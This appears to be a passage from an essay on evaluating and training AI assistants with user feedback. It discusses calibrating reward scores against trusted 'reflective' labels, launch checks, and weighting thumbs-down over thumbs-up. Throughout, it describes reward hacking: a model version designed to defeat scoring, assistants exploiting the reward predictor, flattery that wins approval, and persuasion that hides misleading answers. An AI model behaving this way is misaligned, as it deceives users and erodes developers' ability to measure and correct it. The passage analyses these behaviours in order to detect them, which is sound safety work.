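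Fresh reflective labels can reveal both problems. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrate cheap scores on a small set of trusted labels. For each new version of a model, they collect a few more trusted labels to test whether the calibrated scores are still right on average. They tried this on 4,961 prompts with five versions, one designed to defeat the scoring. With trusted labels on 5% of cases, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at one-fourteenth of the cost. The version designed to defeat the scoring failed the test, and when a version fails, the method gives no estimate of how good it is. Without calibration, the confidence intervals around the cheap scores never contained the true value.

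However, a small test detects only large errors. With 100 fresh labels, the average error has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the 20-point shift in the example would stand out. Detecting a 3-point shift would take about 1,000 labels. The developer also has to keep these labels out of training, because a predictor fitted to them would match them.

When the test fails, the developer has to calibrate again. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a standard version of this process, in which developers collect new human feedback on the updated model's answers and use it to refine the reward model. At Twitter, Milli and colleagues expected to re-estimate their weights regularly because behaviour kept changing. When videos began to play automatically, for example, watching one presumably became weaker evidence that the user valued it. But re-estimation works only if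 the reflective labels remain reliable. If an assistant becomes so persuasive that users no longer notice they were misled, the labels deteriorate and a fresh sample won't reveal it. Hindsight ratings also arrive too late for a developer who trains every few weeks, who would have to rely on specialists or simulated outcomes between surveys.

### Reward, weight-setter or launch check

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things a platform can mean when it claims to maximise a measure. The measure may be a goal for the whole company, a team's target in a long experiment, a test for launching a feature or a term in the ranking formula. An assistant's developer has a similar choice about where to use reflective labels:

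| Role | What the labels decide | Labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The score of every answer during training | Many thousands, or fewer if they correct plentiful ratings | The assistant learns to exploit the predictor |
| Weight-setter | How much thumbs and other rewards count | About a thousand for each setting tested | The best weights change as the answers change |
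| Launch check | Whether users get a new version | About a thousand for each version | Good labels arrive after the launch date |

A predicted reflective label has the most influence when it is used as a training reward. The predictor's mistakes are also most exposed in this use, because the training algorithm compares a huge number of answers by their predicted scores and has many chances to find an error.

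A developer could use reflective labels only to choose how much weight the thumbs reward gets in training. Meta, for example, trained its chatbot with three different weights on predicted hearts, and a developer could collect 1,000 reflective labels on each version and keep the weight that does best. The assistant would have far fewer chances to exploit the reflective labels, because they would only be used to choose among three weights and never to score answers in training. It could still exploit the thumbs reward, but if doing so makes answers worse, the versions with more weight on thumbs should get worse reflective labels.

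The case for a launch check is the strongest of the three because the check needs only a single average, which a small random sample can estimate well. With 1,000 labels on each version, it would usually detect a fall of 6 points in considered approval, even if thumbs ratings had gone up. It would probably miss a fall of 2 points, and several such falls could add up, so the developer should also compare each new version with one from a year earlier. The labels would have to come from specialists or from questions whose outcomes are known within days, since few companies will delay a release for months.

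The people who give these labels should not be volunteers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. These users may spot faults early, but people who sign up to try new models probably differ from those who ask a model for advice about a lease.

### Different weights for thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong suggests a simple rule, which is to use thumbs-downs to find faults and give thumbs-ups little weight. The invented error rates above show when the rule works. They give the following chances that an answer is good:

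| | Flattering answer | Frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rating | 60% | 77% |
| After a thumbs-up | 77% | 98% |
| After a thumbs-down | 20% | 51% |

For flattering answers, a thumbs-down lowers the chance that the answer is good by 40 points, while a thumbs-up raises it by only 17, so the rule is sound for them. A flattering answer with a thumbs-up is no more likely to be good than an unrated frank answer. But a frank answer with a thumbs-down still has about a 50% chance of being good, because many users mark down bad news. An assistant trained on every thumbs-down would therefore learn to stop giving bad news.

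It is therefore safer to use a thumbs-down to send the conversation to a reviewer. If seven in ten conversations with a thumbs-down contain a real fault, compared with one in ten of all conversations, a reviewer who starts with the thumbs-downs finds seven times as many faults per hour. She can pass on an invented figure or a broken command for correction, and leave alone an accurate warning that annoyed someone.

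Some social platforms limit how much any signal from user controls can count, to guard against abuse, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook found that it could identify low-quality content by adding up negative reactions from a diverse set of people across everything an account had posted. A developer could similarly look for kinds of answers that many different users mark down, which would give less influence to one person with a grievance.

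Reviewing only thumbs-down conversations will miss most successful flattery, because the users it pleased pressed thumbs-up or nothing. To find it, developers need reflective labels on conversations that users liked. They can oversample the ones about money, health or a quarrel, as long as they correct for the oversampling when they estimate the average across all conversations.
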